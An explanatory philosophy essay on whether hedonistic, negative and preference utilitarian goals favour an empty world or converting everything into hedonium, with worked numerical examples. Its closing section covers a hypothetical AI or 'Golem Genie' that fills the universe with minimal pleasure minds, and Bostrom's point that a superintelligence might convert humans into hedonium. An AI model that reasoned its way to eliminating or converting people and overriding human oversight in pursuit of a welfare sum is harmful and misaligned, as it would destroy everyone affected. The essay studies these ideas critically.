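# Do hedonistic or preference utilitarian goals imply destroying or converting the world?

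## What do hedonistic, classical and preference utilitarianism tell an agent to maximise?

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the best act is the one that leads to the most welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classic form in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and philosophers have since developed rival versions. Critics argue that a utilitarian agent powerful enough to remake the world would either end all sentient life or turn people, animals and planets into whatever produces welfare most efficiently. The usual example is hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Some utilitarians agree that their theory has these implications and do not find them objectionable.

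Elimination means ending all sentient life and putting nothing in its place. Conversion means replacing existing beings and matter with something that yields more welfare. People loosely call both "destroying the world", but the philosopher Simon Knutsson distinguishes them because conversion may leave far more sentient beings than there were before. In the replacement cases he describes in *The world destruction argument* (2019), the new beings might be genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines.

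### Pleasure or preferences

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook co-written by the philosopher Richard Chappell, identifies four commitments that all utilitarians share: what one ought to do depends on outcomes, the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare in it, a given amount of welfare has the same value whoever enjoys it, and welfare adds up across individuals. These commitments leave open what welfare is and how to add it up when an act changes who will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven narrower claims that the classic utilitarians all accepted, and points out that most pairs of them are logically independent. Someone who dislikes what the claims imply together can therefore drop one and keep the rest.

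Hedonistic utilitarians hold that welfare is pleasure minus pain and nothing else. Pleasure and pain here include any experience with positive or negative valence, meaning one that feels good or bad to whoever has it. People sometimes feel neither and sometimes both at once, so pleasure is more than the absence of pain, and a hedonist has to track the two separately.

Preference utilitarians hold that getting what it wants is good for a being and not getting it is bad. Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that nearly everyone who holds this view of welfare gives stronger desires more weight. People usually want a state of affairs, such as having a friend or finishing a piece of work, which can come about without producing any particular feeling.

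The two measures usually agree. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, guesses that his own selfish preferences match his hedonic interests about 90 per cent of the time. The measures differ over a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, or a person who would refuse a machine that supplied only blissful experiences. Liberty Fund's *Utilitarianism* describes a man who loves shaving off other people's eyebrows and finds a coma patient unattended. The patient will feel nothing, the eyebrows will grow back and nobody will ever know. If only pleasure counts, the shaving is a small gain, but if preferences count, it is wrong so long as the patient's standing wish to be left alone outweighs the man's wish to shave. This second verdict depends on the assumption that an unconscious person still has preferences, which also matters a good deal to whether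 a painless death during sleep takes anything away from the person who dies.

### How the welfare adds up

On the total view, the welfare of newly created beings adds to the value of an outcome just as the welfare of existing beings does. The total is the number of individuals multiplied by their average welfare. *Population Ethics*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of 100 people at welfare level 10 and 200 people at level 5. Both totals are 1,000, so on the total view they are equally good. On the average view, the smaller population is better because its average welfare is higher. A single ecstatic person is also better on the average view than ten billion people who are each very slightly less happy, which is one reason the view has few supporters.

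Greaves stresses in *Population axiology* that the total view needs a zero point, which philosophers usually put where a life starts to be worth living. An empty world has a total of zero, so where they put the zero point determines which populated worlds are better than an empty one.

The prior-existence view, as Singer (2011) defines it in *Taking Life*, restricts the sum to beings who will exist whatever we now decide, which can include people not yet born. It appeals to the many people who want to make others happy but are, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's phrase, "neutral about making happy people". Singer nevertheless finds the view inadequate. If rich countries go on burning cheap fuel, different people will meet and have different children, so those who live in the damaged climate centuries from now would never have existed under a greener policy. If their lives are still worth living,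 the prior-existence view gives no grounds for objecting on their behalf.

Negative utilitarians leave out pleasure. By Knutsson's definition, an act is right if and only if it results in no more total negative welfare than any other available act.

Write P for a being's lifetime pleasure, S for its lifetime suffering and Σ for "add up over". The goals are then:

- Classical utilitarianism: Σ (P − S), over every being who ever lives.
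- Average hedonistic utilitarianism: Σ (P − S) ÷ N, where N is the number of beings who ever live.
- Hedonistic utilitarianism on the prior-existence view: Σ (P − S), over only those beings who exist whichever option the agent takes.
- Negative utilitarianism: −Σ S, over every being who ever lives.
- Preference utilitarianism: Σ (w × f), over every preference of every being, where w is the strength of the preference and f is +1 if the world satisfies it and −1 if the world frustrates it.

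All five assume a common scale on which one being's pleasures or wants compare with another's, and philosophers still dispute whether there is one.

### Four options and their scores

Suppose an agent can choose between four futures, with invented amounts of pleasure and pain.

| Option | Pleasure | Pain | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Earth | 60 | 40 | 20 | −40 |
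| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Painless conversion | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Conversion with some pain | 1,100 | 50 | 1,050 | −50 |

A classical utilitarian should choose conversion with some pain. This option contains 50 units of pain, more than Earth does now, but its 100 extra units of pleasure outweigh the additional pain compared with the other conversion. The empty world ranks last because it has no surplus of pleasure over pain, while Earth now has a modest one.

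For a negative utilitarian, the same option is the worst of the four. The empty world and painless conversion tie for best, because only pain affects the score and a thousand units of bliss add nothing. Knutsson points out similar cases, in which killing and replacing everyone would increase both pleasure and suffering. A theory that weighs the two equally can approve of the killing in these cases, but negative utilitarianism cannot. Negative utilitarians are therefore not the only dangerous ones, contrary to a common impression.

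Intermediate theories count pleasure but give pain extra weight, and the ranking changes as that weight grows. At a weight of 1.5, Earth's 40 units of pain cancel its 60 of pleasure, so keeping it is no better than an empty world. At a weight of 2, the two conversions tie at 1,000, and above that the painless one ranks higher. The conversion with some pain falls to the level of an empty world only at a weight of 22.

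The prior-existence view reverses the classical result. If all of Earth's pleasure and pain belongs to beings alive when the agent chooses, keeping Earth scores 20 and every other option scores 0, however happy the replacements would be. Scoring the options on the average view requires the number of beings in each world, which the table doesn't give. An empty world has no average score, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

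The table has no column for killing because, on all these theories, a death matters only through the welfare it removes, causes or makes room for. Under classical utilitarianism, painlessly killing eight billion people is therefore as great a loss as declining to create eight billion equally happy people.

### What a preference utilitarian would need to know

A preference utilitarian can't use the table to choose, because on their view pleasure and pain matter only so far as somebody wants pleasure and wants to avoid pain. The table leaves out what the beings now alive want, including what they want for things other than their own lives. For example, Tomasik mentions deep ecologists who would like nature to stay untouched even if no human is there to see it.

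The preference utilitarian goal also leaves open which beings have wants about the future. Singer argues that a sudden, painless death frustrates the desires of a self-aware creature that wants to go on living, but not those of a creature with no sense of itself as existing over time. So how well the empty world satisfies preferences depends partly on facts about animal minds.

Conversion would create new beings, presumably with new preferences that the agent could satisfy in full. Under the formula above, each of these would count as a credit, but Singer doubts that it should. Giving water to a thirsty person is good, but nobody makes himself thirsty just because there is plenty of water. Singer suggests treating each new preference as a debit that satisfying it only cancels, so that f becomes 0 for a satisfied preference and −1 for a frustrated one.

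The choice between these rules can determine whether the agent should convert Earth. Suppose the people now alive hold preferences of total strength 500, all for their own survival, and conversion would create satisfied preferences of strength 5,000. With credits, conversion scores 4,500 and keeping Earth scores 500. With debits, conversion scores −500 and keeping Earth scores 0. Singer admits that the debit rule has an awkward implication. Everyone dies with some desire unmet, so even a splendid life has a slightly negative score, and by this rule a universe that never contained life is better than one full of flourishing people. Singer thinks the peopled universe is better, but to justify this he has to appeal to a kind of value that does not depend on preferences.

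Preference utilitarianism also depends on what counts as a preference. A preference could be a felt desire, such as hunger or the urge to pull one's hand out of scalding water. It could be a judgement that one thing is better than another, for example that a one-in-ten risk of death is better than a lifetime of severe pain. Or it could be whatever a person chooses or would choose. A mouse has felt desires but probably makes no judgements about value, so a theory that counted only judgements would leave it out.

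People can also get what they most want and still be miserable. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) describes a smoker who spends a month craving cigarettes but always wanting even more not to have one. He gets what he most wants all month, and he is miserable. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, then keeps you supplied for life. The drug gives no pleasure, but the sum of your satisfied desires goes up every day. An agent that maximised this sum would have a reason to addict everybody. Parfit's remedy was to count people's preferences about their lives as a whole. Heathwood would count only desires in which the thing wanted genuinely appeals to the person, and leave out mere dispositions to pursue it.

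Many preference utilitarians would also replace people's actual preferences with idealised ones, the preferences they would have with more knowledge, more experience and clearer reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reason, which is that a man may want to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is beer, when it is acid. Tomasik thinks some such correction is unavoidable but concedes that there is no single way to make it and that different procedures may give very different results. Heathwood rejects idealisation entirely. Nearly everyone alive would presumably object to conversion, but on the idealised version the agent in the table must also ask whether they would still object after learning everything relevant about it. The answer may depend on which procedure the agent uses.

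### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

All the formulas above are criteria of rightness, meaning that they state what makes an act right but not how anyone should decide what to do. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculation before each moral judgement, and Sidgwick thought that general happiness might be better served if people often acted from other motives. The usual comparison is with a golfer, who does not solve equations before swinging even though the laws of physics govern the ball's flight. Utilitarians nearly always advise following ordinary rules against lying, stealing and killing, because people who calculate case by case make serious mistakes. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* reports no known defender of constant calculation.

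So a utilitarian can hold that conversion would be the best outcome and also that no human being should attempt it. This may not be very reassuring. Knutsson observes that the act would still be right by the theory's own standard if it did turn out best. He adds that the best habits of mind for most people may not be the best for a president or dictator, and that if any decision calls for explicit calculation, one with everything at stake is a strong candidate. The distinction between the best outcome and what to attempt disappears for an optimiser, meaning an agent, human or artificial, that selects whatever reachable outcome scores highest on its stated goal.

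Such an agent would still have to deal with uncertainty, commonly by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. By this method, a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 50 per cent chance of saving 150. Using the table's values, if an attempt at conversion with some pain either succeeds or leaves an empty world, a classical utilitarian does better by trying than by keeping Earth once the chance of success exceeds about 2 per cent. If failure would instead leave a world with a net score of −1,000, the chance has to be nearly 50 per cent.

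## Which utilitarian goals favour an empty world?

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make killing everyone a duty. Knutsson calls this the elimination argument. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published it in 1955 as a problem for his own theory that some evils are so bad that no good can make up for them.

In English, the argument that minimising suffering favours an empty world began as a reply to Karl Popper, who had proposed replacing the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagines a ruler who can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so killing them would certainly reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to do it. Smart treats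 this as obviously wicked.

Smart's argument applies even to a world that is not miserable, provided that killing everyone causes less suffering than lies ahead. He draws the same conclusion about individuals: a painless murder would benefit the victim, and a somewhat painful one might too, given the toothache and illness that most people will suffer. Popper had also listed two other principles, tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny, and the ruler would presumably break both. Smart replies that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which cannot happen once everyone is dead.

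Popper was probably never a negative utilitarian. According to Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper accepted that Smart's conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but said he had meant it as a rule of thumb for public policy. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought that charity required this reading of Popper, in a 1989 paper also called *Negative utilitarianism*. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in its *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, disputes that Popper meant only a rule of thumb, since he called the fight against suffering a duty, but agrees that he was not a utilitarian. Ord still thinks the argument succeeds against anyone who is a negative utilitarian. He writes that such a person would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved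 would be small compared with that of everyday life.

### How much suffering it takes

Knutsson considers two cases. In Elimination, someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. In Paradise with Suffering, the world has become a paradise but would contain some suffering, possibly mild and brief, if it continued. Negative utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right in both cases. In Elimination, a negative utilitarian can defend this by describing how badly most sentient beings on Earth actually fare, as Knutsson does at some length. Paradise with Suffering is harder to defend because that argument isn't available.

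Ord distinguishes four strengths of negative utilitarianism, which differ in how they rank the paradise. In the table, which includes classical utilitarianism for comparison, the paradise is assumed to contain enormous happiness and one pinprick.

| Theory | How it weighs suffering | World with extreme suffering and much happiness | Paradise with one pinprick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | Empty world is better | Empty world is better |
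| Lexical | No happiness outweighs any suffering | Empty world is better | Empty world is better |
| Lexical threshold | No happiness outweighs suffering beyond a certain depth | Empty world is better | Paradise is better |
| Weak | Suffering counts more, at a finite rate | Depends on the rate and the amounts | Paradise is better |
| Classical | Equal weight | Depends on the amounts | Paradise is better |

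Ord illustrates the pinprick with a woman in a heavenly garden who pricks her thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose. She finds that the scent more than makes up for the pain. The lexical theory would still require destroying everything good about her world if that would spare her the prick. Ord seems right that this shows contempt for her interests rather than concern for them.

The weak theory avoids this result but has a related problem. Giving suffering more weight than happiness requires a common unit for the two, and Ord argues that the only workable one is how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing. If everyone's life contains 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, these lives are good for the people living them. But with a weight of 3 on suffering, each life scores −5, and an empty world is better. An agent with a weak negative goal could therefore end a world in which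 everyone was glad to be alive. Socrethics, a website on suffering and ethics, also acknowledges that the total can turn negative on moderate versions of the theory because of the way they scale pain.

### Classical utilitarianism and a negative sum

R. N. Smart thought that ordinary utilitarians could explain why the ruler's act is wicked by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed, but this works only if there is enough happiness to outweigh the suffering. The past is the same whichever option the agent takes, so a classical utilitarian choosing between life on Earth and an empty world compares the expected future sum of pleasure minus pain with zero. If that sum is negative, the empty world is better, and killing everyone painlessly would be right unless an even better option were available. Knutsson calls this case Traditional Utilitarian Elimination.

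J. J. C. Smart held that a classical utilitarian could be a "benevolent world exploder" only if they shared Schopenhauer's belief that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson points out that a much weaker belief would be enough, because future beings could make total well-being negative even if all beings now alive were happy. A classical utilitarian who uses expected values could even have a reason to prevent a future they thought would probably go well. For example, a future with a 60 per cent chance of a total of +100 and a 40 per cent chance of −200 has an expected total of −20.

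A negative utilitarian can never do better than an empty world, but a classical utilitarian would choose one only if no alternative, including killing and replacing everyone, could make total well-being positive.

### Is the sum negative?

The philosopher David Benatar argues that the quality of human life is "actually quite awful" and that people overrate their own lives because of psychological biases. Ord thinks the average life contains a good deal of positive wellbeing. If most human lives were bad on balance, he argues, your mother's death would be a great benefit to her, and the best healthcare system would be the one that saved the fewest patients. These implications are hard for a pessimist about human life to accept, but they don't show whether total wellbeing is positive or negative. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that humans are a small minority of sentient beings.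 A person can therefore think that human lives are well worth living and that the total is still negative once animals are counted.

Knutsson reports how two experts, agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and animal welfare specialist Sara Shields, scored the lifetime welfare of farm animals in the United States on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Animal | Shields's score | Norwood's score |
|---|---|---|
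| Meat chickens | −8 | 3 |
| Caged laying hens | −7 | −8 |
| Fish | −7 | – |
| Pigs | −5 | −2 |
| Dairy cattle | 0 | 4 |
| Beef cattle | 2 | 6 |

These are judgement calls, as Knutsson says, and he finds Norwood's too optimistic. The disagreement over broilers (chickens raised for meat) matters most because there are so many of them. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives figures of nearly nine billion broilers produced for slaughter in the United States in 2007 and about 320 million laying hens. Broilers live for four to eight weeks, so roughly a billion are alive at any one time. If we treat the scores as momentary welfare levels and assume that all the hens are caged, the total welfare of broilers and hens is about +0.6 billion on Norwood's scores and −10.5 billion on Shields's, and its sign depends on how bad it is to be a broiler.

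One study of broilers just before slaughter, which Mogensen cites, found that about 28 per cent were in some pain from leg problems and 3.3 per cent could barely walk. At that age each bird has about 0.7 square feet of space. But broilers also have plenty of food and water, and litter to scratch in, and Norwood and Jayson Lusk concluded that broiler farms "do not cause large-scale suffering". Mogensen knows many people who find this very hard to believe, but expects that if Norwood and Lusk are wrong, they are not wrong by much.

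Wild animals are far more numerous, and the main argument about them starts from how they reproduce. A lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 fry, and a cod a million or more. In a stable population, only about two young per pair survive to breed. Nearly all the others die early, many in pain and before they can enjoy much. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering therefore probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in his model and concluded that the corrected version leaves open which is greater. The argument from early deaths does not depend on that model, but it depends on what very young animals can feel. Mogensen notes that a newly hatched fish may be barely conscious, in which case its life, if bad at all, is only slightly bad.

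A classical utilitarian adds up the welfare of all sentient beings, so enough slightly bad lives can outweigh billions of good ones. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10,000 trillion ants. Suppose that ants are sentient, that each has a lifetime welfare score of −0.0001, and that each of eight billion people has a score of +100. The people then total 800 billion and the ants −1,000 billion, so the sum favours an empty world. With numbers like these, an error too small for anyone to detect in a single ant would reverse that conclusion.

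One estimate that Mogensen mentions puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, so total welfare might depend far more on how their lives go than on any animal now alive. Knutsson cites the historian Edward Peters, who thought that late twentieth-century torture methods caused far more intense pain than earlier ones, and Knutsson expects future torture to be worse still. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate how common such torture will be among 10²⁸ people, so the evidence is too weak for a classical utilitarian to either establish or rule out a negative total.

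### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Many people think that some suffering is too terrible for any amount of happiness elsewhere to make up for it. This is the lexical threshold view, and Mogensen derives it from premises that look more innocent. Call a life lousy if it falls just short of being worth living, and tortured if it is one of extreme suffering. There are two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
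- Enough lousy lives can outweigh any group of good lives, however large and however happy.

Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of lousy lives, say a million. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million lousy ones. That contradicts the first premise, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives. By the second premise, adding a group of blissful people to the world, however large, would be bad if enough lousy lives were added with them. Adding one tortured life with the blissful people instead would be even worse, so no amount of happiness can compensate for one tortured life.

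Someone in the future will almost certainly live a life like that, so it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody else ever came into existence. Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion and offers two ways to soften it. One is to set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. The other is that the view only ranks outcomes and doesn't determine what anyone should do, so there may be separate reasons to preserve humanity. The second doesn't apply to an optimiser, which acts on the ranking alone.

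Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable doesn't help much either. A weaker conclusion still follows, that some number of tortured lives, rather than just one, cannot be compensated for. If that number is ten billion and 10²⁸ people are still to come, the expected number of tortured lives stays below it only if each person's chance of such a life is below one in 10¹⁸.

A better way out is to reject one of the main premises. Classical utilitarians reject the first, because on a simple sum a large enough number of lousy lives is worse than ten billion lives of agony. Ord's argument against thresholds supports them. He imagines a scale of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no step on the scale makes things infinitely worse, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. Since enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick,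 enough can then outweigh agony too. Anyone who keeps the threshold has to accept a sudden jump on this scale, in the number of people in pain, or in how much good happiness can add up to.

Rejecting the second premise would mean that some lives are so good that no number of lousy lives can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and one for more trivial things. The second score matters only when the first is tied. If an ant's life is bad only in trivial ways, no number of ants could then cancel the value of the best human lives. This theory is not hedonistic utilitarianism, though, because hedonistic utilitarianism gives autonomy no value of its own.

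### Frustrated preferences

A preference utilitarian can favour an empty world without appealing to pain. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige defends antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all. Like the debit rule that Singer considered, this view implies that no world can score higher than an empty one. If a trillion people get everything they want, except that one of them misses a bus, their world scores slightly below zero and is worse than an empty one. The case has the same structure as Paradise with Suffering, but with a frustrated preference instead of a pain.

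Fehige accepts this. He compares a fully satisfied person to a barrel filled to the rim, in a passage that Knutsson (2024) quotes with approval. Taking out one glass of water makes the barrel a little less full, and one frustrated wish likewise makes an existence a little worse than neutral. The comparison shows why the loss is small, but it assumes that satisfying every wish only brings a person up to neutral. Anyone who thinks that a long and happy life is better than no life will deny this. Knutsson thinks that an empty population is the best possible, and attributes much of the disagreement in population ethics to differences in such basic judgements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* names Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug as the most interesting published critics.

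On this theory, a world where nobody had ever existed would contain no frustrated preferences, but emptying a populated world would frustrate the preferences of everyone who wanted to go on living. The essay *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* makes the same distinction in defending views on which creating happy people adds no value. On such views, it can still be bad to thwart people who already exist.

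A goal of minimising frustrated preferences counts against killing everyone only if humanity would otherwise die out soon enough. Suppose that killing everyone would frustrate preferences of total strength 500, and that if life goes on, each generation will die with unmet preferences of total strength 20. The totals are equal after 25 generations, so if humanity would last longer than that, killing everyone now would minimise frustration. Fehige's antifrustrationism ranks worlds by how good they are, and he needs further principles to derive duties from that ranking. An optimiser whose goal was to minimise frustration would act on the ranking without those principles.

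### Would the world stay empty?

Defenders of negative utilitarianism often answer that killing everyone would not minimise suffering. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again, an objection that H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins raised in 1963. Suffering may also exist elsewhere in the universe, and the philosopher David Pearce argues that humans may one day be able to reduce it if they survive. If other civilisations are going to settle space, humans getting there first might reduce suffering.

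Knutsson presents objections to these replies. A surviving humanity might spread suffering to other planets instead of relieving it. If all sentient life on Earth ended, a new species able to settle space might not have time to evolve before the planet became uninhabitable. He concludes that there are considerations on both sides and does not try to settle the question.

Whether eliminating life would reduce expected suffering depends on what would happen afterwards and what humanity would do if it survived. Suppose that life on Earth will contain 1,000 units of suffering if it continues. If everyone dies, there is a 10 per cent chance that life evolves again and produces 2,000 units, which is an expected 200. Elimination is then better by 800. If there are also 5,000 units of suffering elsewhere, which a surviving humanity has a 20 per cent chance of preventing, continuing is better by 200.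 If there is also a 5 per cent chance that humans spread into space and create 10,000 new units, elimination is better again, by 300. These probabilities are guesses, and small changes in them reverse the result.

The replies may well stop an actual negative utilitarian from wanting everyone dead, especially when combined with the case for cooperating with people who have other aims. But they don't change the ranking of outcomes. A permanently empty universe, if achievable, would still tie for first place, and an agent that became powerful enough to keep Earth lifeless would lose one of its main reasons for sparing it. The replies also don't affect Paradise with Suffering, because the description of that case specifies the suffering that would follow each choice.

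Classical utilitarians who think the expected total of happiness minus suffering is negative can use most of the same replies. They can also say that if life evolved again it might be happy, which for them would count in favour of starting over.

### Adding autonomy to the goal

Another response is to change what negative utilitarians minimise. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, replaces suffering with the frustration of two basic needs. All sentient beings need to avoid suffering. Autonomous agents also need to run their lives by their own will or reason, and Häyry counts frustrating this need as independent of suffering and just as bad. Under his deferral clause, the theory gives no verdict when reducing one party's frustration would increase another's. The decision then has to rest on further considerations such as logic, common sense and proportionality.

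Häyry applies this to extinction. If everyone freely agreed to end humanity, doing so would be rational, since it would stop all further frustration, but it would not be a moral duty. If humanity as a whole chooses to continue, it accepts the suffering this involves, and no outsider gains a duty to press what he calls the Big Red Button. In his view, dissenters may end their own lives but not other people's. Animals don't make such choices, but most avoid death, and Häyry thinks it safer to treat this as something like a will to survive.

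Karim Akerma, an independent scholar, thinks the revision is unnecessary. His *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"* (2023) argues that people suffer when others override their will, so negative utilitarians already count any violation of autonomy that someone feels. He sees no harm in violations that nobody feels. He imagines himself suffering alone on an island, having written in his diary that he wants to live. If someone killed him instantly and nobody ever found out, he argues, he would not be worse off, because he would no longer exist. He says the same of killing everybody at once. He therefore accepts, though he calls it "grotesquely counterintuitive", that murdering one person in a robbery is worse than instantly abolishing the human race, because the robbery leaves people behind to suffer from it.

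Akerma's argument depends on the claim that a preference is violated only if its holder feels the violation. Häyry denies this when he makes autonomy independent of suffering, and most preference utilitarians would deny it too. On their view, the castaway's wish to live is enough to make his death bad. Akerma consistently works out what follows if only felt harm counts, but many readers will take the result as a reason to think other things count as well.

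Häyry's theory has a different weakness. Counting frustrated autonomy among the things to minimise does not by itself protect anyone. Killing everyone now would override the will of those alive today, but it would prevent all the pain and frustrated autonomy of future generations. An agent that simply added up these frustrations could therefore still favour killing everyone. The theory blocks this with a rule that nobody may settle such conflicts by adding up. Häyry acknowledges that this deferral clause is a side constraint that takes his theory outside standard utilitarianism. Other philosophers have added human rights to negative utilitarianism for the same purpose. Both kinds of rule limit what an agent may do to bring about the best outcome, but they do not change how the theory ranks an empty world.

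## Why would a pleasure maximiser convert the world instead of improving it?

The argument for converting the world is that improving it would waste resources, because a human body needs a lot of energy, land and material for each unit of pleasure the person feels. A classical utilitarian with unlimited power over the planet could cure every disease, abolish pain and re-engineer people's brains so that everybody felt wonderful. That seems kinder than killing everyone, but by this argument it would produce less pleasure from the same resources.

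Suppose a fixed supply of energy can support ten people as they are now, each of whom will have 10 more units of pleasure. If a pleasure maximiser re-engineered their brains, each would have 1,000. The same energy could instead run a thousand artificial minds designed for pleasure, with 2,000 units each. The totals are 100 for keeping the people as they are, 10,000 for improving their lives and 2,000,000 for conversion. Improvement produces a hundred times as much pleasure as doing nothing, but 1,990,000 units less than conversion, so the maximiser would choose conversion.

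These figures are invented. The argument itself has six premises:

1. Only pleasure and pain matter in themselves.
2. The pleasure of newly created beings counts as much as the pleasure of beings who already exist.
3. It makes no difference who or what feels the pleasure.
4. Humans and other animals are far from the cheapest source of pleasure.
5. Resources are limited, so whatever supports a person is not available for anything else.
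6. No rule forbids killing existing beings or using them as material.

An agent that accepts all six claims should stop supporting people and animals as soon as it can put their matter and energy to better use. Classical utilitarianism commits its adherents to most of these claims, but the ones about efficiency and scarcity are empirical. If resources were unlimited, the agent could make everyone now alive blissful and create the artificial minds too. If people produced the most pleasure per unit of resources, the agent would want more people.

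### From replacement to hedonium

The earliest version of the argument involved no special technology. *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing* (Jamieson, 1984) describes a "Replacement Argument" that had led many philosophers to reject total utilitarianism. According to this argument, a utilitarian "cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive" if they are replaced by equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. The killing would be not just permissible but a duty if the replacements would be even slightly happier.

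Knutsson bases two cases on this. In Suboptimal Earth, an agent can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, which would make total future well-being higher, though perhaps only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world already contains no suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. If the paradise would have contained a million units of well-being and its replacement a million and one, classical utilitarianism implies that the killing is right.

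Neither case specifies what the best replacements would be. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers what would produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. The Sun gives out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and animals' nervous systems use only part of what life uses. Very efficient computers could run emulations of animal brains with much less energy, and programmers could then strip the software down to whatever features matter for pleasure. Shulman calls the result "hedonium", and its counterpart for pain "dolorium". If a civilisation that had settled the galaxy spent a significant share of its resources on either, human and animal life would make almost no difference to the hedonistic total.

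A "utilitronium shockwave" is the same project spreading through space, with self-copying probes converting whatever matter they reach. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce thinks that classical utilitarians seem committed to it, and that they would convert humans and other animals too. This would hold even if the technology were thousands of years away, because a utilitarian has no reason to care less about pleasure just because it comes later. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, Pearce (2014) calls conversion "the inescapable outcome" of applying classical utilitarianism on a cosmological scale.

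Pearce himself hopes to improve the world, using biotechnology to raise everyone's mood so far that their worst moments are better than our best, while keeping enough variation for them to think and respond to the world. He suggests that people like this idea and dislike utilitronium partly because they expect to survive the mood change but not the conversion. He also questions how much this should matter, since people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it. A classical utilitarian can count the wish to survive only for the pleasure and distress it causes, and both end when the person dies.

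*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives the best-known illustration of a pleasure maximiser converting the world. It describes an unstoppable "Golem Genie", named after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie will enforce whatever consistent moral principles you give it, throughout the universe and for ever. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, it will gather all available resources and fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. The outcome is strange because the genie can use methods nobody would think of and lacks the common sense to rule them out.

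Muehlhauser and Helm think an extremely powerful AI with the same goal might do something similar, though they don't claim to know exactly what. They take our dislike of such worlds as evidence that pleasure is not the only thing we value. This is some evidence against hedonism, but a hedonist can reply that nobody has experienced pleasures like these. It is also an open question whether identical copies and endless loops are worth as much as the argument assumes.

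The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that if hedonistic utilitarianism is the true moral theory, a superintelligence that discovers this and acts on it has a reason to turn all matter, including us, into hedonium. Better moral reasoning would therefore save us only if hedonistic utilitarianism is false. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses Bostrom's point and disagrees with the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who argue roughly that an AI with a trivial original goal, such as winning at Go, would realise that killing everyone was wrong if it were sufficiently intelligent.

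The genie's choice of the smallest possible mind is a guess. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that the best size depends on whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than the resources a mind uses. Suppose a mind that uses c units of resources has a welfare of c^k. Then B units support B ÷ c such minds, and total welfare is B × c^(k−1). If k is below 1, the total is highest when minds are tiny, as in the Golem Genie's universe. If k is above 1, a few giant minds are better. With a million units and a k of 0.5, minds that use 1 unit each produce a total of 1,000,000, while minds that use 10,000 each produce only 10,000. With a k of 1.5, the large minds produce 100 million and the small ones still produce a million. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship between resources and welfare changed in some special way at around our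 size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence. They add that even if our size were ideal, our brains would not be, because much of our cortex processes fine visual detail and blind people are no less aware than anyone else.

### Is conversion more objectionable than an empty world?

Many philosophers cite the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism while sympathising with classical utilitarianism. Knutsson thinks this is inconsistent. He claims that Suboptimal Earth and Suboptimal Paradise count against classical utilitarianism at least as much as elimination counts against negative utilitarianism. He also notes that academics have barely mentioned the replacement argument since 1984.

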